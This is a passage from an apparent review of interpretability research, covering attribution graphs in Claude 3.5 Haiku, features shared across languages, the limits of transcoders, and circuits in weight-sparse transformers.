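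An addition feature's output can also be used in different ways. In the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9, but they also activate features that continue the calculation to 27. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, favour continuing the calculation. The addition features perform the same addition whether 9 is the final answer or an intermediate result, but different outgoing connections matter in each case. This resembles adaptive rewiring, though the evidence comes from a single graph.

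### Features shared across languages

In the earlier paper *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and found single features that respond to the same concept in several languages. Some features were also active on images of the relevant concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoders had seen only text. But a shared representation doesn't establish that the model also performs the same calculation in each language.

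Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The attribution graphs for the three prompts had a similar structure. In each, features for smallness and for antonyms activated features for largeness, while separate features represented the language of the prompt and led the model to answer in that language.

Of the 27 features that the researchers grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three pruned graphs. Neither figure estimates how much of the whole circuit the languages share, because the 27 exclude features specific to one language.

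The interventions give more direct evidence that these features do the same job in all three languages. When the researchers replaced the antonym features with synonym features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. When they replaced the smallness features with heat features, also taken from English, it gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. However, the synonym features had to be about four times as active as normal before the answer changed.

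To measure sharing more broadly, the researchers translated paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese. For each pair of languages and each layer, they calculated the Jaccard index of the features active anywhere in the two versions and compared it with the index for unrelated paragraphs. Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers were shared more. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The increase was especially large for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, two pairs of languages that don't share an alphabet.

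Anthropic concludes that shared circuitry increases with model size, but it compared only two models. Each model needed its own transcoder, so differences between the transcoders' dictionaries could contribute to the measured increase. The comparison also counts active features without testing what they do.

The results are also compatible with the language-specific signals that Franco and colleagues found in mGPT, since Claude 3.5 Haiku has language-specific features as well. English also has a privileged position in the model. The shared features for largeness often promote the English words "large" and "big" more directly than they promote the equivalents in other languages.

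### Objections to attribution graphs

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their case studies from these successes and describe them as existence proofs. The addition feature therefore shows that this kind of reuse occurs in a large model, but not how common it is. Li and Subramani found that in Gemma-2-2B, most features in one example's circuit did not recur across the task.

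The features also miss part of what the MLP blocks do. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the features without error nodes in a smaller 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only 50% of test prompts. The test was demanding because it excluded tokens that the original model predicted confidently.

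Error nodes remove the mismatch on a given prompt, but Shi and colleagues point out that these nodes do so by absorbing whatever the transcoder fails to capture. In one case, the model refused a scrambled-text request for malware. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the cause of the refusal.

They answer this objection mainly by testing each graph with interventions in the original model. Across pairs of features, influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the earlier feature. Predictions were reasonably accurate one layer after an intervention but became much worse over many layers, so the evidence supports direct connections better than long chains.

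A larger gap is that the graphs don't explain why attention heads attend where they do. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", an induction head finds "Sally" because it followed the earlier "Aunt". The graph shows that information about "Sally" reaches the end of the prompt, but not why the head attended to it. In the multilingual circuit, the antonym features also seem to act on the features for largeness by changing where heads attend. The graphs therefore leave out much of the mechanism behind the reuse of attention heads in GPT-2.

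A transcoder can also split one general feature into several narrow ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger dictionaries tended to have more specific features. Counting shared features could therefore miss a common function, so Lindsey and colleagues call the generalization they found a lower bound.

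But counts of shared features can also be too high. Some features are still polysemantic, such as one that responds to Michael Jordan and even more strongly to the word "synergy". Such a feature could appear in two circuits for unrelated reasons. Grouping features by hand can make two circuits look alike if different features get the same label. Interventions such as the swap from 1995 to 1998 are less prone to these problems than counts.

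Since each graph describes one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues also looked for connections that hold across prompts. They calculated how strongly each feature's output points along the direction that a later feature reads:

global weight from s to t = (sum of the vectors that s writes before t's layer) · (direction that t reads)

Many of the largest weights made no sense, because features that are never active together can still overlap in the residual stream. When the researchers kept only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 addition prompts, most connections became interpretable. For example, the features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 both feed into features for numbers ending in 5. The connections used for addition are therefore not specific to 36 + 59. Outside such narrow domains, the researchers found most global weights difficult to understand.

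Transcoders may not recover the model's actual steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows, in a toy model that computes logical functions, that a cross-layer transcoder can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step paths that has the same output. Ameisen and colleagues had already seen something similar in the 18-layer model. On a prompt about Copenhagen, transcoders trained on one layer at a time gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features at the first layer.

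*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) retested another result from Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which features for a rhyming word were active before the model began the line. Using open models and open transcoders, the study confirmed one of three claims. It did not recover the other two, one of which was that features for the planned word are active in advance, but it does not present this as a refutation. Neither follow-up concerns the addition or multilingual features.

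### Training models with few connections

Researchers can train a model whose units are easier to interpret, instead of extracting features from a finished model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. They started with a dense model and gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

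This discourages superposition because spreading a feature across many dimensions uses many weights. If a feature occupies 100 dimensions of the residual stream, a neuron needs 100 nonzero weights to read all of it. If the feature has its own dimension, the neuron needs only one, which leaves the other 99 for other computations.

The same pressure also removes a kind of polysemanticity that doesn't involve superposition. In the earlier example of two features rotated by 45°, reading either feature takes two weights, while reading an unrotated feature takes one. Cleaner units in a sparse model are therefore not evidence that superposition caused all the mixed units in a dense one.

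Gao and colleagues looked for circuits for 20 simple coding tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest set of units that reached a target loss, with all other units fixed at their average activations. The units were individual neurons, attention channels, and reads from or writes to the residual stream. One mask had to work for every prompt in the task, whereas an attribution graph covers only one prompt.

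Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss. The researchers measured size by the number of edges, meaning nonzero weights between two units. A dense model has a weight between almost every neuron and every dimension it can read, so its circuits would have more edges even with the same number of units. The sparse circuits therefore don't necessarily use 16 times fewer units.

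The quotation-mark circuit has 12 units and nine edges. One neuron in the first MLP block marks the position of the opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. A head in layer 10 uses the position signal to find the mark and copies the single-or-double signal to the end of the string.

Sparse models are less capable for their size. With the total number of weights fixed, pretraining loss rises as more of them are set to zero. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes it more capable and its circuits smaller. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and the researchers had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

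To connect their results to ordinary, dense models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with linear maps to and from a dense model's activations. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and transferred that change to the dense model, which became much more likely to output the other mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect, and they describe these experiments as preliminary.

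### Do sparse circuits share fewer units?

Gao and colleagues did not measure how many units the circuits for different tasks share, so they did not establish whether sparse models have less overlap than dense ones. They describe the circuits as disentangled because each is compact and its task fails without it, but two compact circuits could still use the same units. They acknowledge that, especially on complex tasks, concepts remain spread across units also used for other tasks, though much less than in dense models.

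The main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network. The circuit uses only nine of them, so the other 32 could let the same parts work on other tasks. Gao and colleagues released the circuits, so other researchers could calculate how much they overlap and test whether ablating one circuit harms performance on the other tasks.

Wilam (2026), in *CSP-Atlas*, mapped 106 Python concepts in one of the released models: 43 kinds of syntax, such as loops and imports, and 63 built-in objects, such as "print". Wilam wrote 50 prompts for each of 1,276 combinations of syntax and object. A concept's circuit contained the outputs of the MLP blocks that were consistently active regardless of what the concept was combined with.

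Some of these outputs may respond only to a keyword. To check, Wilam wrote prompts that contained the keyword without the syntax, such as the word "break" inside a comment, and removed any output that was also active on those prompts. Six kinds of statement (import, from-import, break, continue, pass and assert) had similar sets of remaining outputs. These statements have unrelated purposes, but none of them contains a block of code.

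This suggests that the model reuses units for a common structural property. The sets are small, though. At the strictest activation threshold, layer 5 had only ten such outputs across all six statements. Wilam recorded activations only at the last token of each prompt and did not ablate anything, so the shared outputs may not affect how the model handles these statements. Wilam also had no dense model for comparison.

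Later studies disagree about how much the sparse circuits reveal. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that researchers could interpret many individual weights, far more than in dense models. But *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicated the main results and presented evidence that the extracted circuits do not match the model's true computations. If so, overlap between the circuits might not reflect overlap between the units the model uses.

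*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) analyzes overlap in dense models and in models with 75% of their weights set to zero. As its title indicates, the conclusions depend on the extraction and comparison methods. Its sparse models are also far less sparse than the models with one nonzero weight in 1,000, where the pressure against sharing should be much stronger.
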